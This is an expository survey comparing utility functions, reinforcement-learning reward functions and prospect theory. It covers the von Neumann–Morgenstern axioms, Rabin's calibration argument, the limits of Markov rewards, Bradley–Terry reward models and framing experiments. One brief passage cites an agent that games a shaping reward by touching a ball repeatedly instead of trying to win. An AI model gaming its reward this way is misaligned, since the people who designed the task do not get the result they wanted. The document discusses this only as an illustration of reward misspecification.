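# Simple utility functions and richer reward functions as models of human and artificial choice

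## Utility functions, reward functions and what makes one more complex

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that, when choosing between gambles, a decision-maker prefers the one with the higher expected value of that number. Economists have modelled people this way since the 1940s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a similar function called a reward function, which scores each step of the program's experience. In their simplest forms, both functions leave out things that influence people's choices, such as whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss and the wording of the options. Psychologists and economists have written richer functions that include these influences. How much better the richer functions describe people matters to economics, and now also has practical importance for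 AI developers, who train systems on records of human choices.

### Expected utility

The idea of utility began with a puzzle about a game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here that sum is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end, so the expected value is infinite. Yet nobody would pay much to play. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces the standard answer to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that people weigh the utility of money, which grows more slowly than the amount. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, ignoring whatever the player already owns, the game's expected utility is ln 4, so it is worth the same as 4 dollars for certain.

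In general, for a gamble that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, expected utility is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

and the person picks the gamble for which this is highest. A curve u that flattens as wealth rises produces risk aversion, since the next dollar up adds less than the last dollar down takes away. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising such a sum. The units are arbitrary: doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, changes no choice.

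Economists usually infer people's utility functions from their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this method of "revealed preferences" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and note that much of machine learning has inherited it.

### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state s of its surroundings, takes an action a, and receives a number R(s, a). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as finding a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total

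$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent scores higher by reaching it sooner.

Murphy calls maximising expected total reward an instance of maximising expected utility, with the agent's whole history as the outcome and the total reward as its utility. But a reward function scores individual steps and is used to train the agent to make choices, whereas an economist's utility function summarises choices that someone was already making. A wrong reward function therefore produces a badly behaved agent, while a wrong utility function only gives a bad prediction. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a little extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying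 to win.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising a running total of reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright. David Silver and three co-authors, including Sutton, claimed in 2021 that one number per step can represent many kinds of goal, including risk-averse and risk-seeking ones. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contests their preference for single-number rewards as the general solution. Calling a function a "reward" does not determine how simple or rich it is. A designer could measure an agent's reward in plain dollars, or in dollars passed through a formula that imitates human feelings about loss.

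### What prospect theory adds

The best-known formula of that kind comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) attached value to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and replaced probabilities with "decision weights". *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the model as cumulative prospect theory, the version most later work uses. Readers need four terms to follow it.

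- The **reference point** is the level from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. It may be present wealth, an expectation or a goal.
- **Loss aversion** means that a loss weighs more than a gain of equal size. Its strength is written λ.
- **Probability weighting** means treating stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are when valuing a gamble.
- A **framing effect** is a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words.

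The *Prospect Theory* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the effect of the reference point with Anthony, who owns 1 million dollars, and Betty, who owns 4 million. Each can either end up with 2 million for certain or take an even chance of ending up with 1 million or 4 million. If they share a utility function over wealth, they must choose alike, because the final outcomes are the same for both. But measured from what each already owns, 2 million is a gain for Anthony and a heavy loss for Betty, so the textbook predicts that Anthony will take the sure thing and Betty will gamble.

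Cumulative prospect theory values a gain or loss x, measured from the reference point, as

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & x<0\end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman allowed different exponents for gains and losses, but the median estimate was 0.88 for both, so one letter will do here. An exponent below 1 means that the step from 0 to 100 dollars matters more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. The median λ was 2.25. For probabilities the formula is

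$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a prize counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%.

When a gamble has more than one possible gain, the weight of each gain depends on its rank, which is what "cumulative" refers to. Suppose a player rolls a die, wins the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. The best prize, 6 dollars, gets the weight w(1/6). The 4-dollar prize gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), because the chance of winning at least 4 dollars is 1/3 and the chance of winning more is 1/6. The 2-dollar prize gets w(1/2) − w(1/3). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this scheme because their 1979 method, which transformed each probability separately, could rank one gamble above another that was at least as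 good in every respect.

The parameters came from an experiment in which 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford made repeated choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. Each student attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of 25 dollars. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student's choices and reported the medians. Researchers have since come to treat those medians almost as defaults, though 25 students are a small sample for that purpose.

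The formulas account for framing only in part. Tversky and Kahneman divided a choice into two phases, in which a person first forms a picture of the options and then values what she has pictured. The formulas cover only the second phase, and they wrote that no formal theory of the first was available. Wording therefore enters the calculation mainly by moving the reference point. If an employer describes a payment of 450 dollars as 50 short of the usual 500, the worker may see a loss where she would otherwise have seen a gain, and λ then applies. The formulas don't predict which wording will have that effect.

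### One coin flip, two answers

Take a fair coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. Its expected value is a gain of 5 dollars.

A person with 20,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would accept a fair coin flip that wins her 110 dollars or loses her 100. Winning raises her utility by ln(20,110/20,000), or 0.00548, and losing lowers it by 0.00501, so the average change is about +0.00024. The flip is worth about 4.72 dollars to her, slightly less than its expected value of 5 dollars. Anyone with logarithmic utility and more than 1,100 dollars would accept it.

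Now use cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 medians and present wealth as the reference point. The win has a value of 110^0.88, about 62.6. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129.5. An even chance gets a weight of 0.421 on the gain side and 0.454 on the loss side. The total is

$$0.421\times 62.6-0.454\times 129.5\approx -32$$

and the person refuses. The −32 is in units of value, equivalent to a sure loss of about 21 dollars. Her wealth never enters the calculation, so the answer is the same for a student and a millionaire.

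Nearly all of the refusal comes from loss aversion. With λ at 1 and everything else unchanged, the total is about +0.2, and the person barely accepts. The exact size of the refusal is less reliable. These parameters imply that she would need a possible win of about 274 dollars before she agreed to risk 100. When Tversky and Kahneman asked their students what win would balance an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median answer was 202. The parameters are medians taken separately, so together they may not describe any actual person.

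The same arithmetic causes trouble for the story of Anthony and Betty. With the 1992 medians, Anthony values the gamble more than a sure gain of 1 million, because an even chance of gaining 3 million is worth 1.5 million on average. So he gambles, as Betty does. Their situations still differ because of the reference point, but whether they choose differently depends on the numbers.

### From values to choice probabilities

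Neither function so far allows for mistakes or changes of mind. Real people, offered the same gamble twice, sometimes answer differently. Modellers therefore add a choice rule, which turns values into probabilities of choosing. The usual one is softmax, also called the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here U(c) is the expected utility of option c, and the sum runs over all the options. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best. Murphy presents the same formula in reinforcement learning as a way to make an agent explore, trying promising actions more often but still sometimes trying the others.

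The value of β means little without the scale of the utilities. With β at 1, the logarithmic chooser above accepts the coin flip 50.006% of the time, so she chooses almost at random. To accept 73% of the time, she would need a β of about 4,200. The prospect-theory chooser, also with β at 1, would almost never accept.

Whatever the value of β, softmax makes errors no more likely than correct choices, so it predicts that a person with logarithmic utility will accept this flip at least half the time. If she turns it down nine times out of ten, the assumed utility function is wrong, and adding noise will not fix it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that noisy rationality cannot account for systematic departures from rationality, such as framing effects and loss aversion, which they say prospect theory models better.

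When there are only two options, softmax becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The scores r(A) and r(B) represent how good each option is, with β absorbed into their scale. If A scores 1.1 more than B, people choose A about three times out of four. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that noise makes the perceived difference between the scores vary around the true difference according to a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution.

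In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developers then train the language model on those scores. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry formula as the default objective for training reward models on such comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's strong assumptions: one number captures each answer's quality, only the difference between scores matters, preferences are never circular, and who makes the comparison has no effect. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

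Even when the assumptions hold, adding 50 to every answer's score changes none of the predicted choices. The scores are therefore only relative and have no natural zero, unlike the value function in prospect theory, which has a kink at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns for this reason against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It also recommends checking the model on comparisons it has not seen.

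### Three senses of "complex"

People who call one function more complex than another may mean that it has a longer formula, can fit more kinds of behaviour, or takes in more information. A function that is more complex in one of these senses is often, but not always, more complex in the others.

Formula size is the easiest kind of complexity to count. Logarithmic utility has nothing to adjust once the person's wealth is known. Cumulative prospect theory has five adjustable parameters: two exponents, λ, and one weighting parameter each for gains and losses. But a longer formula can leave behaviour unchanged. In reward shaping, which Murphy describes, designers add a term to the reward at every step to guide the agent's learning. If that term is the discounted "potential" of the new state minus the potential of the old one, the total reward changes only by a constant and the best policy stays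 the same.

The range of behaviour a function can fit is a separate matter. A utility curve over wealth with a thousand bends would still predict the same choice for Anthony and Betty, while prospect theory can predict different choices with only five parameters. But a model that could fit almost any pattern of choices gains little support from fitting the one that occurred. Tversky and Kahneman saw this problem in their own theory, which, left unconstrained, had too many parameters to estimate for each person. Choosing specific formulas reduced the number, but then a poor fit might be due to the formulas rather than the theory.

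A function can also be more complex in the information it needs. A rule that gives 1 if today's pay beats yesterday's and 0 otherwise is shorter than any formula above, but it cannot be computed from today's pay alone. Many goals likewise depend on more than the present moment. Murphy mentions MineDojo, a project that trains agents in the video game Minecraft on goals such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done this, so the reward model uses a sequence of recent frames. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current step.

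How much information a function takes in depends partly on how the modeller defines states and outcomes. Murphy notes that a modeller can always include the whole history in the current state. Economists can do the same with outcomes. If "2 million after owning 4 million" and "2 million after owning 1 million" count as two different outcomes, an ordinary utility function can assign them different numbers, and Anthony and Betty no longer have to agree. The reference point has moved from the function into the description of the outcome. With enough detail added to outcomes, expected utility would be compatible with nearly any choice, including choices that change with the wording, and would predict very little. It is therefore hard to assess whether a simple utility function fits people without first specifying what counts as an outcome.

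### Describing people and acting for them

All of this concerns how well a function describes people, but a function that describes them well can be a bad one for an artificial agent to pursue on their behalf. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treats utility theory as an account of how a rational agent should choose and prospect theory as an account of how people do choose. It holds that prospect theory predicts human decisions better but still bases its artificial agents on utility theory, adding that an agent that deals with people should take their way of reasoning into account.

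Naudé similarly suggests that AI systems may resemble the perfectly rational agent of economics more closely than humans do, though he adds that they too have limited information and computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that expected utility describes people poorly and that rationality does not require an agent to maximise it. On their view, replacing a simple utility function with prospect theory would improve predictions of people's choices but leave open what an agent ought to do.

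The coin flip shows why the two questions need separate answers. Suppose an assistant manages money for someone who turns down every such bet. A model with λ at 2.25 predicts her refusals well. If the assistant also adopts that model as its own goal, it will refuse for her, at an expected cost of 5 dollars each time. If it maximises her logarithmic utility instead, it will accept bets she would have turned down. The assistant could not work out which of these she would want from λ alone, even if it knew the value to two decimal places.

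## Mathematical results on what a single function can represent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem gives the exact conditions under which a utility function can describe someone's choices between gambles. Economists have used it to work out what refusing a small bet implies about a person's other choices, and AI researchers have used it to determine which goals a reward function can express.

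### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns a person who compares gambles, and it has four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B in her eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance p of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance p of B, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is and however small p is.
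- **Continuity.** If she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with a choice between snacks. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must pick one of two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. On heads, one coin gives her an apple and the other gives her a banana. On tails, both give her chocolate. Under independence, she picks the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

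A sketch of the proof shows where the utilities come from. Suppose she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last. We assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. By continuity, some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good to her as a certain banana. If that chance is 60%, the banana has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace the banana with this equivalent gamble wherever it appears, so a fair coin flip between a banana and chocolate is as good to her as a 30% chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise. Any gamble over the three snacks is likewise equivalent to some chance of an apple, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

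Without independence, the replacement step fails. For example, cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters ranks 3,000 dollars for certain above an 80% chance of 4,000, because the 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61 and 4,000 dollars is worth about 1.29 times as much as 3,000. If both chances are divided by four, the theory ranks the larger prize higher, because the 20% chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 has a weight of 0.29. No utility function can produce both rankings, since dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged.

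Probability weighting causes that violation. Loss aversion alone violates none of the four axioms, because they don't specify what counts as an outcome. An outcome could be a gain or loss as easily as a level of wealth. Economists traditionally defined outcomes as final wealth, and loss aversion conflicts with that choice.

### Rabin's calibration argument

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, examined what follows if a person with a utility function over wealth turns down small bets. Take the coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100, and suppose she refuses it at every level of wealth w. Then

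$$u(w+110)-u(w)\le u(w)-u(w-100)$$

Suppose also that her utility curve never gets steeper as wealth rises. Each of the 110 dollars on the left then adds at least u′(w+110), the slope of the curve at the top of the range. Each of the 100 dollars on the right adds at most u′(w−100). Therefore

$$110\,u'(w+110)\le 100\,u'(w-100)$$

So her marginal utility, the worth to her of one more dollar, falls to 10/11 of its former level or less over every stretch of 210 dollars. That is a very fast decline. Set her marginal utility at present wealth to 1 per dollar. The next 210 dollars add at most 210 units of utility, the 210 after that at most 191, and all the money in the world adds at most

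$$210\left(1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\dots\right)=2{,}310$$

Marginal utility rises by at least a tenth with every 210 dollars lost. Losing the first 210 dollars lowers her utility by at least 210 units, and losing the next 210 lowers it by at least 231. A loss of 1,640 dollars lowers it by more than 2,310 units. She must therefore refuse any fifty-fifty bet that could lose her 1,640 dollars, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

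Rabin's own figure is 1,000 dollars, a sharper result that he obtained by comparing the utility of whole blocks of money instead of slopes. Let r be the utility of the last 100 dollars she owns. Because she refuses the flip, the next 110 dollars add at most r, the following 110 add at most 10/11 of r, and no prize adds more than 11r. Losing 200 dollars lowers her utility by at least 2r, losing the next 200 lowers it by at least another 2.2r, and losing 1,000 lowers it by at least 12.2r in total.

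Hardly anyone would turn down a coin flip that wins a billion dollars or loses $1,000. So if people do refuse the small flip at every level of wealth, a utility function over wealth cannot explain why.

### Replies to the argument

The premise that a person refuses the flip at every level of wealth is open to doubt. Nobody has observed this in one person, and someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the flip only if she were very poor. Rabin therefore also used a weaker premise, which assumes only that a person refuses the flip while she has less than 300,000 dollars and that her utility curve never gets steeper above that level. Under this premise, a person with 290,000 dollars must still turn down an even bet that loses 1,000 dollars or wins about 718,000.

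If she refuses the flip only at her present wealth, the argument no longer works. A utility curve with a sharp bend at exactly 20,000 dollars would explain why someone with 20,000 dollars refuses, without implying anything strange about large bets. But if she then inherits 5,000 dollars and still refuses, the bend must now be at 25,000 dollars. It has moved with her wealth, which makes it a reference point.

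Cox and Sadiraj made a different reply, summarised by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. They argued that the problem affects the utility of wealth but not the utility of income. If the outcomes are changes in income, her refusals of the flip at different levels of wealth all reveal the shape of the same small part of the curve, around zero. The reply is correct, and the four axioms allow it. But it keeps the expected-utility formula by replacing the traditional outcomes, levels of wealth, with changes from present wealth, and a utility function over such changes already contains the main idea of prospect theory.

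Giving up independence does not obviously solve the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that do not use expected utility. This suggests that the problem comes from using final wealth as the outcome, and that replacing the expected-value formula would not be enough.

### Expectations as the reference point

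If the reference point moves, a theory has to state where it moves to. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that it is what the person recently expected. In their model, someone who consumes c after expecting r has utility

$$u(c\mid r)=m(c)+\mu\big(m(c)-m(r)\big),\qquad \mu(x)=\begin{cases}\eta x & x\ge 0\\ \eta\lambda x & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here m(c) is ordinary utility from consumption, and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss relative to what she expected. The parameter η sets how much these feelings matter, and λ measures loss aversion. If she expected a gamble, she compares what she gets with each outcome the gamble could have given and averages the results.

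If m is plain dollars, η is 1 and λ is 3, a dollar lost in the earlier coin flip counts only twice as much overall as a dollar gained, because ordinary utility makes up part of both. If the offer takes her by surprise and she expected no change, winning is worth 110 + 110 = 220 and losing is worth −100 − 300 = −400. The average is −90, against 0 for refusing, so she refuses.

Now suppose she has been expecting to play. Playing gives an average of 5 dollars in ordinary utility. A quarter of the time she wins after imagining a loss, and a quarter of the time she loses after imagining a win. These comparisons contribute −105, for a total of −100. If she backs out, she gives up the 110 dollars she might have won but feels relief about the 100 she might have lost, for a total of −115. Backing out is worse, so she plays.

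Kőszegi and Rabin required a person's expectations to match what she will choose given those expectations, and they called a plan that meets this requirement a personal equilibrium. Both plans in this example qualify. When several plans qualify, their model has her adopt the one with the highest utility, which in this example is to refuse.

The model also avoids Rabin's absurd conclusion. With the same numbers, a person unexpectedly offered a 50-50 bet that risks 1,000 dollars accepts it once the prize exceeds 2,000 dollars. But the function alone doesn't determine her choice, because it also depends on what she expected, which is harder for a researcher to observe than her bank balance.

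### Writing the reference point into the outcome

A defender of utility functions could answer that Kőszegi and Rabin's formula is a utility function over pairs of what a person gets and what she expected. For any fixed expectation, she chooses the gamble that gives this function the highest expected value. The same approach allowed Anthony and Betty to disagree about 2 million dollars.

Describing outcomes in more detail can reconcile erratic choices with a utility function, but the mathematics doesn't limit how much detail can be added. If the description of each outcome includes the date, the wording of the offer and the gamble that produced it, a utility function can perfectly fit any record of a person's choices. The function assigns 1 to every outcome of a gamble the person chose and 0 to every outcome of a gamble they turned down. Swapping the ones and zeros would fit the opposite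 record equally well. Economists can measure how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out, and this model rules out none.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he chooses mountaineering over home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. These choices form a cycle and seem to violate transitivity. Maurice can answer that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome.

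Broome's rule is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, his preferences are consistent. Otherwise, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. Similarly, Betty's disappointment at losing 2 million dollars may be a real harm that belongs in the description of her outcome. Two wordings of the same payment would usually count as the same outcome. A worker who prefers 450 dollars to "50 dollars short of 500" has no reason for the preference unless the wording affects her in some other way, such as making her feel cheated.

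This limit restores some content to the theory, but someone now has to judge which differences it is rational to care about, and that judgement cannot be made from a record of choices alone. The finer outcomes also make the axioms harder to apply. Completeness requires Maurice to rank every gamble over every outcome, including a coin flip that might give him "home, having turned down the mountains" when nobody offered him the mountains. It is hard to see what choice could reveal how he ranks such a gamble.

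### The reward hypothesis as a theorem

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this problem. To find what Sutton's reward hypothesis assumes about goals, Bowling and colleagues treat an agent's whole history of observations and actions as the outcome. If preferences over gambles on histories satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). A designer can then reward each step t by the change it makes:

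$$r(t;h)=u(h\text{ followed by }t)-u(h)$$

Adding up these rewards cancels every intermediate term and leaves the utility of the complete history. So the four axioms already guarantee that some reward function exists, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Together with the other four, it is equivalent to the existence of a reward r and a discount factor γ such that, for any first step t followed by a future h,

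$$u(t\text{ followed by }h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The first step adds a fixed amount and multiplies the value of everything later by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This factor may make the future matter less, but it cannot reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose the factor is always 1, and an agent faces an even chance of two futures and has to do a chore before one of them. The axiom then requires that the agent not care which future the chore delays, even if one is far better.

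*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that a simple sum of rewards may not be enough to represent preferences that meet the four axioms and ignore the past. The agent may also need a signal that multiplies later rewards.

Kahneman and Tversky showed that people's choices often break the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, so a person could have a consistent goal and still choose badly. This reply treats loss aversion as a mistake in pursuing the goal. If avoiding losses is part of what the person wants, the reply does not apply, and whether an assistant acting for her must obey the axioms is an ethical question.

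### Risk aversion and step-by-step rewards

Even logarithmic utility is difficult to turn into a Markov reward. Applying a concave function to each payment can make the agent favor several small payments over a larger single one, when the designer only wanted it to be cautious about the total. Suppose the designer takes the square root of each payment. Payments of 9 and 16 dollars earn a total reward of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single payment of 30 dollars earns about 5.5. With no discounting, the agent prefers 25 dollars in two parts to 30 dollars at once.

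Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can rank every possible history by a curved function of another reward's total. If two rewards rank all histories alike, their totals differ only by a change of scale and starting point. A Markov reward therefore cannot express logarithmic, exponential, quadratic or other standard risk-averse utilities of another reward's total. Skalse and Abate explain that a cautious agent's willingness to gamble can depend on how much it has already earned, but a Markov reward does not depend on past earnings.

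One of these utilities comes back if the discount factor may vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Exponential utility of total money G is 1 − e^(−αG), where α sets the degree of caution. After a payment of x,

$$1-e^{-\alpha(x+G)}=\big(1-e^{-\alpha x}\big)+e^{-\alpha x}\big(1-e^{-\alpha G}\big)$$

This has the required form, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αx) and a discount factor of e^(−αx). (If x is a loss, the discount factor is above 1, which their main theorem excludes but a relaxed version permits.) Logarithmic utility doesn't have this form, because someone with it takes more risks as she gets richer.

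Exponential utility works because the person's attitude to a bet never depends on her wealth, which is also Rabin's premise. If α is just large enough for her to refuse a single coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 (about 0.0009 per dollar), she refuses it at every level of wealth. She must then also refuse every 50-50 bet that could lose about $765 or more, whatever the prize. The kind of risk aversion that fits most easily into a step-by-step reward therefore leads to Rabin's absurd conclusion.

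### Other goals that Markov rewards cannot express

Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward even when no chance is involved. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A smaller example from the same paper shows why. An agent visits two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and should press different buttons in the two rooms. If a reward makes both acceptable policies, left-then-right and right-then-left, optimal, then both buttons must be equally good in each room. Pressing left twice is then also optimal, even though it is not an acceptable policy.

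Abel and his co-authors also checked how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment or determines that none exists.

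How serious this is depends on what counts as a goal. If the designer wants one particular policy, the task is trivial, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out, because the reward can be +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate accept this but reply that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Bowling and colleagues reject one of Abel's counterexamples because it ranks two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and which therefore lead to identical histories. That objection does not apply to the two-button task, whose failure they trace to the fifth axiom.

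Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum. No such sum expresses the goal of collecting food and water and maximising whichever total is smaller, because the agent's best next move may depend on what it has collected so far. They also discuss instructions about what remains possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". For one known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write a reward accordingly, but no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

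Absolute priorities violate a different axiom, continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that no gain elsewhere justifies even a tiny chance of it. Continuity fails because adding any chance of this disaster to the best safe option makes it worse than every other safe option. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that the agent then needs two numbers, compared in order. It first maximises the probability of avoiding the disaster, and uses expected reward only to choose between equally safe policies.

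Completeness also fails if someone cannot compare justice with mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

### Adding history to the state

A single function can express many of these goals if the agent's state records more of the past. An agent with logarithmic utility needs a running total of its money, and the agent with two buttons needs to know which one it pressed in the first room. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the state includes a "stock" of what the agent has accumulated, so the agent can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a set range.

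Bowling and colleagues' construction also applies to language models, where a reward model usually scores a complete answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each state identifies everything written so far, any score for the whole answer can be split into rewards for the individual steps. The reward for each step is the difference between the score after it and the score before it.

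An agent that records everything it experiences would almost never see the same state twice. With ten possible experiences at each step, for example, there are 10²⁰ different histories of 20 steps. To learn, the agent needs a summary that leaves out most of the past.

The claim that an agent maximises reward is also nearly empty if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history. A designer can then make any consistent pattern of behaviour optimal by assigning +1 to each action that fits it and −1 to each that doesn't, so no observed behaviour could show that the agent was not maximising some reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that we learn only a little about how AI systems will behave by analysing them as expected-utility maximisers.

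The claim regains content when the modeller restricts what the state may contain. A tight restriction can still allow for loss aversion, because the modeller needs to add only the reference point, which is a single number, and a rule for updating it. Framing effects are harder to accommodate, because the state would have to record the wording of each offer and the modeller would have to treat differences in wording as part of the agent's goal, which Broome's rule would usually exclude.

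## Experiments and field studies of reference points, loss aversion and framing

To test whether a utility function needs a reference point, a researcher has to change that point while holding final wealth fixed and see whether people's choices change. Kahneman and Tversky first did this with written questions. Economists later looked for the same behaviour in professional golfers, marathon runners and taxi drivers. Since 2024, they have also debated whether some of the best-known laboratory results have anything to do with risk.

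### The same outcomes described as gains and as losses

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper describes two choice problems with the same possible outcomes in final wealth. In the first, 70 people imagined that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. The certain 500 was chosen by 84%. In the second, 68 people imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A utility function over wealth must therefore rank the two options the same way in both problems.

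Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters predicts the majority choice in both problems. It values an even chance of gaining 1,000 at about 0.77 times a sure gain of 500, and treats an even chance of losing 1,000 as about 0.84 times as bad as a sure loss of 500. Loss aversion doesn't contribute to this result, because λ multiplies both options in the second problem and neither in the first. The two problems are good evidence that people respond to gains and losses instead of final wealth, but they don't show how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain.

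*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) compared choices between the same two programmes when their outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. Students were asked to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. A second group of 155 read about the programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

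Critics noticed that the sure options are incompletely described. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may not assume that all of them die. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this explanation on 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom chose between options with every outcome spelled out. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete. The remaining effect is harder to reconcile with a stable utility function, because readers had no missing outcomes to fill in.

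All the 1979 choices were hypothetical, and most of the people making them were students. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the original questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency and the sums. They replicated 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts, though the effects were often smaller than in 1979. Any confusion caused by the original questions could also recur when they were reused, so the replication doesn't establish why people answer as they do.

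### Mugs, traders and the endowment effect

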